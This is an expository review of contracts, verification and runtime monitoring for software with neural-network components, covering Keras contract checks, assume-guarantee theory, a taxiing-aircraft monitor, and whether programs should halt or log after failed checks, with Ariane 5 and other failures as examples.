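The strongest evidence for contracts in machine learning comes from the libraries used to build and train networks. *Design by Contract for Deep Learning APIs* (Ahmed, Imtiaz and colleagues, 2023) presents DL Contract, a system whose checks found 259 bugs in 272 faulty programs. The researchers added 15 contracts to Keras, a widely used library, so programmers who use Keras get the checks without writing any themselves.

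Their main example is a program that should learn to read handwritten digits with about 99% accuracy. It contains three mistakes. The last layer uses the wrong mathematical function, the program measures its errors with a formula meant for two classes instead of ten, and it passes in brightness values from 0 to 255 without scaling them down. The program doesn't crash, but it trains for more than five minutes and ends with about 10% accuracy, which is no better than guessing. With the contracts in place, it reports all three mistakes in about five seconds.

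The scaling mistake breaks a precondition of `fit`, the Keras function that trains a network. This precondition requires the largest and smallest input values to differ by no more than 2. The other two mistakes are harder to catch with an ordinary precondition, because the right choice for one call depends on earlier calls. Ahmed and colleagues therefore let contracts refer to the network under construction as well as the arguments of the current call.

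`fit` also has a postcondition that checks for overfitting, in which a network keeps improving on its training examples while getting worse on new ones. The check fails if the error on new examples rises from one pass through the data to the next while the error on the training examples does not.

Ahmed and colleagues also ran the contracts on 257 correct programs and got 18 false alarms (7%), which they attribute to randomness in training. The condition on overfitting, for example, can raise a false alarm when the error on new examples rises briefly by chance. The checks added about 15% to the running time, and developers can switch them off in production. The 95% detection rate may be lower for unfamiliar mistakes, because the researchers wrote the contracts for common kinds of bug and tested them on existing collections of those bugs.

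In an earlier stage of this research, *What Kinds of Contracts Do ML APIs Need?*, Khairunnesa, Ahmed and colleagues (2023) studied questions about four machine-learning libraries on Stack Overflow, a forum for programmers. They narrowed 51,674 posts down to 1,565 and extracted 413 contracts from the accepted answers.

The most common kinds of contract were familiar from ordinary software. Many restrict a single argument of a function. Others set the order of calls, such as training a model with `fit` before calling `predict`. Programmers usually broke these contracts early in a project, when a check could save the most time. The sample includes only problems that people asked about and others rated highly, so it probably leaves out mistakes that nobody noticed.

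Both studies concern how code uses a library. A specification exists for that use, so a violation points to a specific line that somebody can fix. Khairunnesa and colleagues state that they did not try to check whether the resulting systems were reliable. A digit reader can satisfy all 15 DL Contract checks and still read a particular 7 as a 1.

### What practitioners can't specify

Heyn and colleagues interviewed ten people who develop models for critical systems, mostly in the car and telecommunications industries. They identified 17 difficulties that engineers face when they try to specify the learned part itself.

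Some of the unclear requirements concerned the training data. One interviewee, whose team was required to collect data in varying weather, asked, "What does that mean?" Another wanted to know how much of the data should show darkness, rain or snow. A third pointed out that a requirement for images to contain a road doesn't specify what the road should be like.

Five interviewees also had difficulty defining what a runtime monitor should measure and what limits it should have. Many models output a confidence score, but the interviewees did not know how it related to correct behaviour. A monitor also uses some of a car's scarce computing power. One interviewee said that adding a second check reduced the share of real objects that the system detected.

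The interviewees got little help from safety standards. ISO 26262, the main safety standard for electronics in cars, sets acceptable failure rates for hardware. An interviewee explained that it sets none for software and regulates the development process instead. This made sense for code that either has a bug or doesn't, but a network's errors are more like random hardware failures.

Ten interviews can't show how common these problems are, and two of the interviewees were academics, although both had worked on such models in industry. But later work describes the same gap. In *Causal Models in Requirement Specifications for Machine Learning*, Heyn, Mao and colleagues (2025) still call specifying data requirements a challenge. *From Failure to Alignment A Requirements Engineering Framework for Machine Learning* (2026) proposes a framework because engineers still have no systematic process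 for working out the requirements of such systems.

### Ordinary software also lacks full specifications

Kästner thinks the missing specification is a serious problem but not a new one, because complete formal specifications are rare in ordinary software too. Engineers usually work from vague or incomplete descriptions, and make up for this by testing and talking to each other.

Even components that meet their own specifications can conflict. Kästner and colleagues give the example of a telephone system with call forwarding and call waiting. Each feature works on its own, but when a call reaches a busy line, both try to handle it. Engineers have learned to plan for such conflicts. In a self-driving car, for example, the cruise control, emergency brake and map may each output a speed, and the system can always choose the lowest without deciding which component is right.

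This argument is a good reply to anyone who thinks engineers can't build a dependable system around a component with no specification, but it is a weaker defence of postconditions. When the telephone engineers discovered the conflict between features, they could write down which one should take priority. Engineers who discover that a detector misses people with umbrellas can collect more pictures of umbrellas, but they still can't write the rule for detecting a person.

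The other reason is that ordinary code must meet even a partial specification on every input. Kästner notes that nobody would accept a date function that broke a condition for 0.001% of inputs. With a trained model, developers usually measure how often it breaks a condition and decide whether that rate is acceptable. But if a condition follows from physical limits, as the stopping rule does, engineers can insist that every command comply.

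### Testing before release

Properties that compare several inputs are much easier to check before release, when a team can run the network as often as it likes. Kästner recommends testing them on pairs of inputs. A tester might crop a cancer image slightly and check that the diagnosis stays the same, or raise a customer's income and check that the suggested credit limit doesn't fall. The tester doesn't need to know the right diagnosis or credit limit, so the data doesn't have to be labelled. A team can also search for pairs that violate the property.

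Engineers can sometimes guarantee monotonicity by design. Suppose every weight on the gap input and every weight in the later layers is zero or positive, and each neuron's output never falls when its input rises. Then a longer gap can't lower any value in the network, including the final command. This holds for every pair of gaps, so no runtime check is necessary, but the restriction limits what the network can learn.

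Simulators are another way to supply the missing reference answer. A tester who places three pedestrians in a simulated street already knows that the rendered picture should show three. This works only as far as the simulated pictures resemble real ones, and Kästner warns that realistic simulators are expensive and may still lack the variety of an ordinary street.

None of the paired properties shows that the answers are right. A detector that never reports a pedestrian is perfectly robust, because nothing changes its answer, but it would fail the simulator's test. A team therefore needs both kinds of test. Similarly, a simple fairness test that swaps the gender on a loan application shows whether the model uses gender directly, but not whether it uses something that correlates with gender.

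### Monitoring rates after release

Only a large number of calls can break a promise of 99.9%. Developers of online services already act on evidence from many calls. *Machine Learning in Production* (Kaestner and Vasilescu, 2025), a set of course slides, describes two methods. In a shadow release, the new model runs alongside the old one, and developers compare their predictions while users still get the old model's. In a canary release, a small share of users get the new model, and the system automatically goes back to the old one if measures of quality decline.

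Suppose a team obtains correct labels for 10,000 independent frames, perhaps by paying people to examine recordings. It should expect about 10 errors at the promised error rate of 0.1%, and about 20 if the rate has doubled. If the team treats 17 or more errors as a violation, it will wrongly flag a detector that exactly meets the promise about 3% of the time, and it will catch a doubled error rate about 78% of the time. This is a workable check on a rate, but unlike a check that a command is between −8 and 3, it can fail a detector that meets the promise or pass one that doesn't.

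Labels are expensive, so Kästner suggests also tracking how often a deployed model breaks a paired property. The program could run the detector a second time on a slightly cropped copy of every hundredth frame and record how often the answer changes. If that rate rises from 0.2% to 1%, something is probably wrong. This check needs no labels, but it doesn't measure the error rate, because the detector may give the same wrong answer on both versions of a frame.

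All of these methods evaluate a version of the network over days or weeks, and the natural response to a violation is to withdraw that version. By the time the team has counted 20 errors in its sample, cars have already acted on those errors and on many more outside the sample. Restoring the old detector makes later journeys safer but cannot help a car that is braking now.

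## Can a system be given a contract when one of its parts has none?

Engineers can give a system a contract even if nobody can specify one of its parts. They state what the system must never do, model the parts they understand, and calculate what the remaining part has to deliver. For a perception network, this gives a condition on its outputs, derived from the controller and the physics, so nobody has to describe what a car or a runway looks like. But the system is safe only while the network meets that condition, and checking this often requires the information the network was meant to supply.

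### Contracts as pairs

The theory comes from industries such as car and aircraft manufacturing, where a company assembles subsystems from many suppliers. *Contracts for System Design* (Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues, 2018) cites industry figures showing that 63% of integration and testing tasks in car projects ran late, and attributes many such problems to unwritten assumptions.

An assume-guarantee contract is a pair (A, G). A is what a component assumes of its surroundings, and G is what it guarantees if they comply. Benveniste, Caillaud and Passerone (2007), in *A Generic Model of Contracts for Embedded Systems*, treat both as sets of runs, where a run is the complete history of every variable. A component M is also a set, containing every run it can produce. It satisfies the contract if

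M ∩ A ⊆ G

This means the guarantee holds in every run of M in which the assumption holds. If the assumption fails, the component may do anything. A Hoare triple works the same way, but it describes one execution of a piece of code, whereas a run can last a whole journey and include the car's movement.

Suppose the camera network estimates the gap for a hand-written controller. The controller subtracts 2 metres from each estimate and then picks the highest acceleration that the stopping rule permits. The two contracts might be:

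| Part | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Daylight | The estimate is never more than 2 metres too long |
| Controller | The estimate is never more than 2 metres too long | The car never hits the car in front |

The controller also relies on the physical assumptions behind the stopping rule, such as working brakes, which the table leaves out.

A contract (A, G) refines another, (A′, G′), if it assumes less (A ⊇ A′) and guarantees more (G ⊆ G′). This is Meyer's rule for replacing components. A network whose estimates are at most 1 metre too long, at dusk as well as in daylight, can replace the one in the table, but a network that meets the 1-metre limit only on dry days cannot, even if it is better on most journeys.

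To combine two contracts, Benveniste and colleagues first rewrite each guarantee so that it allows anything when its assumption fails. The combined contract is then

G = G₁ ∩ G₂

A = (A₁ ∩ A₂) ∪ ¬(G₁ ∩ G₂)

where ¬ means all runs outside the set. The obvious choice for A would be A₁ ∩ A₂, which would make the outside world responsible for both assumptions. But the network already takes care of the controller's assumption. The second half of the formula allows for this by adding runs that can't happen if both parts keep their guarantees.

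In the example, a run can be in daylight or not, the estimates can stay within the limit or not, and the car can crash or not. That makes eight combinations, and the two guarantees exclude four of them. Only one of the remaining four is in daylight, and in that one the estimates stay within the limit and the car doesn't crash. At night a crash is still possible, but only after an estimate goes outside the limit. The system as a whole therefore needs to assume only daylight to guarantee that the car won't crash.

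Benveniste and colleagues prove that if each part satisfies its own contract, the combination satisfies the combined contract. The proof doesn't depend on how the parts work, so it also applies to a neural network. However, somebody still has to show that the network satisfies its contract, which requires its estimate to be within the limit in every frame. If the estimate is within the limit in 99.9% of frames, at ten frames a second the network breaks its contract about 36 times an hour.

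### Contracts built from the network

Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu (2018), in *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components*, proposed an early way to fill in the network's half. Their example is a car that must stop within three seconds of a traffic light turning red. The brakes and the vehicle have a simple contract: if the network reports "red", the speed reaches zero within three seconds. The network gets many small contracts of the form

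|x − c| < r ⇒ Label(x) = Label(c)

Here c is the centre of a cluster of training examples that share a label, and r is the cluster's radius. A verification tool then tries to prove that the network gives the same label to every input in the region.

The traffic light was an illustration, and the experiments used a drone collision-avoidance system whose networks have just five inputs. The researchers proved 125 regions completely safe and another 52 safe against particular wrong answers. The weaker result can still be useful, because it is tolerable for a car to mistake a green light for yellow but not for red.

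Evidence from proved regions is called "conditional" because it covers only inputs inside those regions, and a runtime guard has to catch the rest. The regions can cover a useful share of the possibilities when a component has five inputs. But a colour picture of 1,000 by 600 pixels has 1.8 million inputs, three for each pixel, so almost every new picture would probably fall outside the proved regions.

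### Working backwards from safety

The alternative is to start from the system's contract and calculate what the missing part must do, using an operation from contract theory called the quotient. *Decomposing Specifications Using the Quotient of Assume-Guarantee Contracts* describes the result as the largest specification of the missing part, meaning the one that leaves its developer the most freedom.

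For the cruise controller, the calculation is short. Suppose again that the car is travelling at 30 metres per second and the one in front at 25, and that the speeds come from accurate sensors. Even full acceleration of 3 metres per second squared is safe at this call if the true gap is at least 40.5 metres, so at that distance any estimate will do. At shorter gaps, the controller may use all the room it thinks it has, so the estimate must be no more than 2 metres too long. It can be too short by any amount, because the car will only brake harder than necessary. The weakest condition is therefore

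true gap ≥ 40.5 or estimate ≤ true gap + 2

This is much less demanding than a postcondition that the estimate be within 1 metre of the truth, but it still contains the true gap.

### The taxiing study

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues automated this kind of calculation in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023). They applied it to an experimental taxiing system similar to the one that He and colleagues monitored. A 24-layer network called TaxiNet estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading error, and a controller uses these estimates to steer. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the centre line and turn no more than 35 degrees away from it.

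The researchers divided the position into left, centre and right, with boundaries 2.7 metres from the line. They divided the heading into left, straight and right, with boundaries at about 11.7 degrees. This gives nine possible estimates, and the controller maps each one to a command: go straight, turn left or turn right. In their simplified model of the aircraft, each command leads to a definite new position and heading. For example, if an aircraft in the centre turns right, it ends up on the right, pointing right. If it doesn't turn left next, it breaks one of the limits.

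They calculated the condition on the network in four steps:

1. Combine the models of the controller and the aircraft, and let the network return any estimate at any time, however wrong.
2. Find every sequence of events that breaks a limit.
3. Delete from these sequences everything that a monitor could not observe.
4. Forbid every sequence of observations that could lead to a violation.

The remaining sequences form the weakest assumption. DeepInfer, described earlier, works backwards through a network's layers, but this method needs neither the network's weights nor its training data.

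The researchers did the calculation twice. The first version includes the aircraft's true state as well as the estimates. For an aircraft that starts in the centre, pointing straight, their model gives these results:

| True position and heading | Safe commands | Acceptable estimates (of nine) |
|---|---|---|
| Centre, straight | Any | 9 |
| Centre, pointing left | Straight, right | 6 |
| Centre, pointing right | Straight, left | 6 |
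| Left, straight | Straight, right | 6 |
| Left, pointing left | Right | 3 |
| Right, straight | Straight, left | 6 |
| Right, pointing right | Left | 3 |

If the aircraft is on the right and pointing right, the network is allowed to misreport it as in the centre and pointing right, because the controller will turn left either way. But if the network reports "centre, straight", the aircraft leaves the taxiway. Engineers can test these conditions on any picture with a known position and heading, and the study's industry partner uses them to help work out requirements for the network.

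### The assumption as a monitor

The aircraft's true state isn't available during operation, so the network estimates it. The second version of the assumption therefore uses only these estimates and serves as a runtime monitor. The monitor starts in a state that accepts all nine estimates. If an estimate makes the controller turn right, the monitor moves to a state that accepts only the three estimates that lead to a left turn. If it receives any other estimate in that state, it aborts.

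Such monitors stay small even when the researchers divide the position more finely:

| Position ranges | States in the controller and aircraft model | States in the monitor | Time to calculate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 99 | 7 | 0.08 seconds |
| 15 | 2,151 | 43 | 0.14 seconds |
| 51 | 23,859 | 151 | 2.9 seconds |
| 101 | 92,709 | 301 | 81.5 seconds |

Păsăreanu and colleagues then measured how often the monitor would intervene. They ran the network on 11,108 images to estimate the probability of each mistake, and entered these estimates into PRISM, a model-checking program. They used it to confirm that the monitored system never breaks either limit. As runs got longer, the probability of an abort approached 1 for both networks they tried, though more slowly for the more accurate one.

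When the aircraft was on the left, the network reported that it was in the centre 68% of the time. In the model, the study's published probabilities imply about an 8% chance that the monitor aborts within the first two estimates. None of these aborts is a false alarm in the model, because each prevents a command that would break a limit. But an aircraft that stops this often isn't very useful, and the study doesn't design a response to an abort.

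The guarantee also depends heavily on the model of the aircraft. The monitor doesn't need the true state because it starts from a known position and calculates where each command should have taken the aircraft. Its seven states match the seven rows of the table above. If wind or a slippery surface moves the aircraft differently, the monitor will be in the wrong state and have no measurement to correct it.

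The model even allows a broken network that ignores its camera and always reports "centre, straight". In the model, an aircraft that starts in the centre, pointing straight, stays there as long as the controller commands "straight", so this network would never trigger an abort. But a real aircraft whose heading is off by 5 degrees, which counts as straight in the model, moves 8.7 metres sideways in 100 metres and leaves the taxiway. The check in PRISM couldn't reveal this problem because it used the same model of the aircraft.

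Another sensor could measure the true state, but many machines don't have one that is good enough. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) proposes writing conditions over a network's embeddings, the lists of numbers it uses to represent its inputs. For example, a monitor could check that a robot doesn't drop an object before reaching the deposit box, without measuring the object's position. But the embeddings are also learned, so the monitor may make the same mistakes as the system it watches.

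### Contracts for a digital twin

The true state matters less when a contract relates only the network's inputs and outputs. In *Contract-based Verification of Digital Twins*, Naeem and Seceleanu (2025) wrote 14 such contracts for a neural network that predicts the behaviour of a wood-fired boiler. The network is a digital twin, or virtual copy, of the boiler.

The researchers wrote each contract as a set of timed automata, which are state machines with clocks. One automaton tracks the assumption, such as "there is enough water", and another tracks the guarantee, such as "the low-water alarm is silent". They simulated the twin, smoothed its inputs and outputs with a moving average, and fed them to the automata. The program UPPAAL then searched for a moment when the assumption held but the guarantee did not.

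The paper reports violations of three contracts. In the first, the twin requested wood when there was plenty. In the second, it raised a false low-water alarm that shut down the burner. Noise in a signal caused both. In the third, the burner cooled but the boiler's temperature didn't change.

The third violation shows how easily a contract and its check can differ. The written contract requires only that the boiler not get hotter while the burner cools, so a constant temperature satisfies it. The published query for the opposite case, a burner getting hotter, is stricter because it requires the boiler's temperature to rise as well. Neither the contract nor the query allows for the time heat takes to reach the boiler, although the discussion of the results mentions an acceptable delay.

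People can write these contracts because they understand boilers well enough. UPPAAL searches every state of the automata, but only for the simulations it receives. If it finds no violation, the twin has met the contract in those simulations but may still break it on other inputs.

### How far a conditional guarantee reaches

Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* that the main weakness of such proofs is their reliance on assumptions about perception that may fail in a new environment. To address this, they calculate how far the guarantee should weaken.

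The researchers first record runs with both the true and the estimated states, and use them to build a model in which each perception error has a range of probabilities. For example, the chance of mistaking left for centre might be between 65% and 71%. A model checker then calculates β, the highest probability of failure these ranges allow. For a new environment, the researchers record more runs and calculate 1 − γ, the probability that the new error rates still fit the ranges. They can then say, with confidence 1 − γ, that the system is safe there with probability at least 1 − β. Wider ranges raise 1 − γ but lower 1 − β.

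In two simulated tasks, this method reliably distinguished familiar environments from changed ones. It needs recordings from the new environment that include the true states, so a carmaker could use it before launching in another country, but not to detect that a car has just driven into its first snowstorm.

Other methods need similar data. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) builds a separate model of perception for each environmental condition, using sensor readings for every combination of condition and state. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues, 2025) constructs provably conservative models and tests them on automatic braking with a modern object detector in a driving simulator.

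### The neuro-symbolic agenda

Zheng and colleagues propose a research agenda that would extend contracts to every boundary in such a system. Perception networks would produce a symbolic world model, an explicit description of objects, their positions and their relations. Planning software would use this description instead of a network's internal numbers. Engineers would write a contract for each component and verify each translation between representations.

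Parts of this arrangement exist, but the whole is a proposal. For example, researchers have proved safety properties of a neural controller for emergency braking combined with a model of the vehicle. Zheng and colleagues list these open problems: how to combine assume-guarantee contracts when perception is only probably correct, how uncertainty passes from one component to the next, and how to weigh proofs, test results and field data together.

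They also propose using large AI models to draft contracts from regulations and accident reports, and independent tools to accept or reject the drafts. These tools can show that a draft is consistent, but a consistent formula may still misstate the original requirement, so people would have to review the drafts too.

An explicit description of the scene can also be wrong. If the network leaves out a pedestrian, the planner may reason correctly from an incorrect description. The agenda therefore calls for interfaces that pass on the evidence and uncertainty behind each statement, but it lists how to do this reliably as one of its research questions.

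### After retraining

The region contracts of 2018 describe one particular set of weights, so engineers have to prove them again after retraining or any other change to the weights. The taxiing assumption comes from the controller and the aircraft, so it remains valid for a new network. However, the error rates measured for the old network no longer apply, and the new one may trigger far more aborts. If engineers change the controller, they have to recalculate the assumption.

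Zheng and colleagues hope that a team could replace one component without verifying the whole system again, as long as the new component satisfies the same contract. This is the main practical attraction of contracts, but if the new component is a perception network, the team will usually have only test results as evidence that it satisfies the contract.

Some systems keep learning while they operate. Bychkov (2026), in *Bounded Coupled AI Learning Dynamics in Tri-Hierarchical Drone Swarms*, requires contracts to hold throughout learning. One contract limits how far a drone's weights can move in each update, which ordinary code can enforce. Another requires the drone's safety responses in dangerous situations to stay exactly as they were before learning began. This second contract is much harder to check, because somebody has to define every dangerous situation in terms of the drone's sensor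 readings. The results are theorems with numerical illustrations, and Bychkov did not test them on real drones.

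## When a check fails, should the program halt or log the failure and run on?

If a failed check shows that the program itself is broken, halting is usually right, as long as something else can keep the machine safe. Logging suits new checks that engineers don't yet trust. Neither response works well when the program is running as built but the network has made a bad prediction.

### Two views of a violation

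In an early draft of the C++ contracts feature, Krzemieński and Ažman (2021) recorded two views of a violation. Some programmers see it as a bug as serious as accessing invalid memory, and think the program must abort at once to prevent further damage. Others see it as information, usually about a bug, though a programmer may also break a contract on purpose to test the check. This second group wants the program to be free to end, jump elsewhere or continue.

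The D language's specification adopts the stricter view. As quoted in *Contracts, Undefined Behavior, and Defensive Programming*, it leaves the program's behaviour undefined after a contract assertion fails. D programmers still disagree about what a failed assertion should do. In *RFC*, a 2025 request for comments on the question, one called it "just wrong" to keep other threads running as if nothing had happened. Another replied that most of the failures they had seen came from ordinary mistakes, such as misusing a library, not from corrupted memory.

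A failed check doesn't show how far the damage extends. If `command` receives a gap of −4 metres, its precondition fails, but the cause may be a wrong minus sign in one line of the calling code or a stray write to memory that has also damaged the network's weights.

### The case for halting

Halting limits the harm a broken program can do. Krzemieński (2023), in *Not halting the program after detected contract violation*, accepts that it is a good default for this reason, even while looking for alternatives. A program that continues may crash later or behave unpredictably, and the symptom may appear far from the cause.

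Halting also limits attacks. In a buffer overrun, an attacker sends more data than the program has reserved space for, and the excess overwrites other memory, often with the attacker's own code. If a check halts the program at the first bad write, the attacker causes an outage instead of taking control of the program.

Halting also makes bugs hard to ignore, since a tester who might miss a slightly wrong number will notice that the program has stopped. Many large projects halt on failed checks in released software. Besides Google's `CHECK`, Neațu and colleagues list always-on checks in Facebook's Folly library, Mozilla's browser engine and WebKit, the engine behind Safari.

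Running on after a failed check can even be more dangerous than not checking at all. Krzemieński and Ažman give an example with two preconditions, shown here in C++26 syntax:

```cpp
int f(int* p)
    pre (p != nullptr)
    pre (*p > 0);
```

Suppose a function `f` has two preconditions. The first requires a valid address, and the second reads the number stored there. The body of `f` also tests both conditions in ordinary code. Now a caller passes a null address. If the program ignores contract checks, the ordinary tests catch the mistake. If it enforces them, it halts at the first precondition. If it only observes them, it logs the first failure and then evaluates the second precondition, which reads from the null address. The program will probably crash there, before it reaches the ordinary tests.

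### Stroustrup's objection

By 2022 the C++ proposal allowed only two settings, ignoring checks or aborting when one failed. Stroustrup (2022), in *Unconditional termination is a serious problem*, objected that many important programs are not allowed to stop. The Linux kernel, for example, has no second system to take over from it. Stroustrup had also seen financial systems where an abrupt end might lose track of objects representing financial assets, and had heard of similar restrictions in small devices such as scuba equipment.

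Switching the checks off in a program that must not stop isn't a good solution, because nobody can be sure of having found the last bug. Libraries make the problem worse. If a library aborts on a failed check, such a program can use it only with its checks off.

Stroustrup's evidence came from `noexcept`, the C++ promise that no exception will leave a function. Programmers had added it widely in the hope of faster or simpler code, but they missed some exceptions and caused crashes in programs that had not crashed before. Stroustrup expected contract checks to cause the same problem on a larger scale, since they depend on values known only when the program runs. The paper gives no counts of such crashes, but the mechanism is plausible.

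Stroustrup wanted a failed check to throw an exception, so that the program skips the code after the check, abandons the faulty operation, records the error and restores a safe state, rather than logging the failure and running on. C++26 later made his approach possible by letting the violation handler throw. It also added the observe semantic, which goes further than he had asked by letting the program continue past the failed check.

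### Abandoning part of a program

Krzemieński lists four situations in which halting may not be the best response:

- The bug is in an isolated part of the program, such as a new plugin, and is unlikely to affect the rest.
- The program can restart its own main function from within.
- A test breaks a contract deliberately.
- The program has run in production for so long that it probably behaves acceptably despite breaking its own specification.

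In the first three cases, the program should resume somewhere else. Only the last is a reason to continue past the failed check, and it is a weak one for a learned component. Ordinary code that has run for years has probably taken most of its possible paths, but a neural network that processes camera images keeps receiving new ones.

Throwing an exception is an awkward way to resume elsewhere in the program after a failed check. When C++ throws an exception, it runs cleanup code for every object being discarded, and that code has preconditions too. If an object was in a bad state when its check failed, its cleanup code may fail the same check. This throws a second exception before the first is caught, which normally ends the program. Many C++ programs also disable exceptions.

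Krzemieński therefore proposed a harsher mechanism. The programmer marks a part of the program as abortable, and a violation inside it makes the program leave that part immediately, without cleanup. This can leave memory unreleased and locks held. A lock gives one thread exclusive use of something. In a car, for example, if the abandoned code held the lock on the brake interface, no other thread could brake. Krzemieński recommends the mechanism only for limiting damage in desperate situations.

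### Ariane 5

The best-known example of halting gone wrong is the loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket in June 1996, which Eiffel Software blames on reused code. The rocket measured its position and movement with two identical inertial units. One was active and the other was a running spare. According to the Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the failure went as follows:

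1. Both units were still running an alignment function that Ariane 5 needed only before launch.
2. The function calculated a number called the horizontal bias, which grew with horizontal speed. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed five times as fast as Ariane 4, for which the software was written.
3. About 37 seconds into the flight sequence, the number became too large for the 16-bit integer that was meant to hold it, and the conversion raised an exception.
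4. The spare unit shut down. The active one followed 0.05 seconds later, for the same reason.
5. The active unit sent diagnostic data to the main computer, which read it as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened.
6. The rocket broke up.

The units followed their specification, which required a unit to report the failure, save the details to memory and stop its processor after any exception. The Board traced this rule to a culture of considering only random hardware faults. If a component in one unit burns out, it makes sense to stop that unit and switch to the other. But a software error affects both units, so both were shut down even though the equipment was healthy. Restarting them in flight was not feasible, because a unit can't easily recalculate the rocket's orientation after a shutdown.

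On Ariane 5, running on would probably have been harmless, since the alignment function no longer served any purpose. The inquiry board recommended that sensors never stop sending their best estimates. *Ariane 5 launcher failure*, a set of lecture slides by Sommerville (2001), argues more generally that shutdown should not be the default response in a system that has no fail-safe state.

Ken Garlington, who had worked on flight-control software for the F-16 and F-22 fighters, pointed out that the Board's recommendation could hide the random hardware faults that the original rule was designed to handle. A unit with a broken gyroscope might keep sending plausible estimates, so the main computer would not switch to the spare.

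### Would contracts have saved the rocket?

Jézéquel and Meyer (1997), in *Design by Contract*, argued that contracts would "probably" have prevented the Ariane 5 crash. They proposed a precondition on the conversion routine that the horizontal bias must not exceed a stated maximum. Testers might have caught the error with such checks switched on. Jézéquel and Meyer doubted that the checks would have stayed on in flight, because the computer had little processing power to spare. Their main argument was that the precondition would have documented the limit in the code, where any competent review team would have compared it with the new rocket's trajectory.

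Garlington (1997), in *Critique of "The lessons of Ariane"*, disputed all of this. The proposed precondition takes a whole number, but the program failed while converting a floating-point number to a whole one, so the exception would have come before the check. The precondition also has no lower limit, although a large negative number would have caused the same failure. More importantly, the project partners had agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the units' specification, so reviewers and testers working from it would not have had the figures to compare with the limit. Garlington thought a test of the whole system on a simulated flight would have exposed the error without any contracts, and the Board also concluded that such a test could have detected it.

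Garlington's strongest point, raised in a 1997 message to Meyer titled *IEEE Computer article on Ariane 5*, is the question of what the supplier would have done with the result of a runtime check. The software would most likely have logged the failure and passed it to the global exception handler, which would have shut the unit down, as happened on the actual flight.

Jézéquel later replied that the original article had been much less ambitious than Garlington assumed. The article's argument about documentation still has some force, because the Board found no justification in the source code for leaving the conversion unprotected. But a runtime contract would have added little, since the software did detect the error. The rocket was lost because the engineers had specified the wrong response to it.

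### Servers that ran on

In *Enhancing Server Availability and Security Through Failure-Oblivious Computing* (2004), Rinard, Cadar and colleagues tested the opposite response, letting the program continue after a failed check. They built a compiler that adds a check to every memory access in a C program. If the program tries to access memory outside its allotted space, the compiled code discards writes and makes up values for reads.

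The researchers compared three versions of several widely used programs with known memory errors. One version had no checks, one halted at the first bad access, and one ran on. In the mail program Pine, the error occurred when a message's "From" field contained many characters that needed a backslash in front of them. The version without checks corrupted its memory and crashed. The halting version exited safely, but it did so every time it started because it reloaded the same message. Users could not read any mail until they removed that field with another program. The version that ran on cut the field short in the list of messages, where nobody could see the difference, and then worked normally. It also processed a folder of more than 100,000 messages without trouble.

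Halting worked well in the Apache web server, which handles requests in a pool of separate processes. When one process ends, the main process starts another, which receives the next request instead of the one that caused the failure.

The file manager Midnight Commander sometimes searched past the end of its memory for a "/" character, and the search would go on forever if the made-up values never included one. Rinard and colleagues therefore made the values cycle through all the small integers, so that the search would eventually find the code for "/" and stop.

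The results are impressive, but Rinard and colleagues chose errors that had already caused security problems. They warn that a program that runs on may follow a path its programmers never considered. Developers may also become careless if they know the system will handle their errors, so the researchers suggest banning the technique during development. Their compiler can log each bad access, but they acknowledge that hiding errors is one of the technique's goals and reduces the incentive to fix them.

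They expect the method to work best where errors have a short "propagation distance", so that a mistake in one request has little effect on the next. In a cruise controller, the effect depends on how long the error lasts. Suppose the network wrongly commands an acceleration of +3 m/s² instead of 0 for a single step of 0.1 seconds. The car speeds up by 0.3 metres per second and needs about 1.5 metres more to stop, but the next command can correct the error. If the error lasts for two seconds, the car speeds up by 6 metres per second. It is then 6 metres too far forward and needs another 33 metres to stop.

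Servers also have later checks that can catch a bad result, which a car may lack. When the mail program Mutt ran on, it produced a shortened folder name. The mail server replied that no such folder existed, and Mutt handled that reply as an ordinary error. In a car, the brakes and engine usually carry out any acceleration command they receive, so a wrong command within the permitted range would take effect.

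### What logging is good for

Logging is the safest way to add a check to old code. Citadel Securities' *How C++26 Contracts Improve Correctness Without Sacrificing Performance* (2026), based on a talk by Timur Doumler, recommends doing this with observe mode, which logs the failure and lets the program continue. For security-critical programs it recommends quick-enforce, which halts the program immediately, because such programs should run as little code as possible after a failure.

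For learned components, logging a failure and running on also lets engineers collect evidence about the check itself. Suppose a car's program halts whenever a picture looks unfamiliar. Engineers could not tell false alarms from real ones, because they would never find out whether the network's estimate of the gap was right. If the program logs the failure and keeps running, they can compare the estimate with a radar reading or with later pictures taken from closer range. After enough comparisons, they know how often the check fails without cause and can decide whether it deserves a stronger response.

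Such a trial is safe only if something else protects the car in the meantime. The log also has to include the picture and the estimate, which the standard C++26 violation report does not contain.

A program can log a failure and still halt, as C++26 programs do under the enforce semantic. The log helps with repairs even if the system is lost. The specification required each of Ariane 5's inertial units to save the details of a failure before it stopped. The rocket could transmit these details only from the first unit to fail, so the other unit's had to come from its memory after searchers recovered both units from the debris. Those details helped investigators reconstruct the sequence of events.

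### Warnings that come too late

A log is useful only if somebody reads it in time. Garlington mentions an incident in July 1997, when a program failed to convert a database of Internet addresses properly. It raised alarms, but the operator did not notice them, and the corrupted database disrupted the Internet for several hours.

False alarms make this more likely. The monitor in the earlier example raised 1,089 alarms in 100,000 frames, so a car using it would log about 390 alarms an hour. A fleet of 10,000 cars, each driven for an hour a day, would log 3.9 million a day, about 92% of them false. Nobody could read them all, so engineers would have to sample the log or rely on another program to sort it.

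Even an attentive person reading the log of a moving machine may have no time to act. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car under computer control killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed an avenue in Tempe, Arizona. The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact, according to Smart Cities Dive. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* explains that Uber's engineers had added "action suppression", which delayed planned braking for one second so that false alarms would not cause violent manoeuvres. The human operator was supposed to take over during that second.

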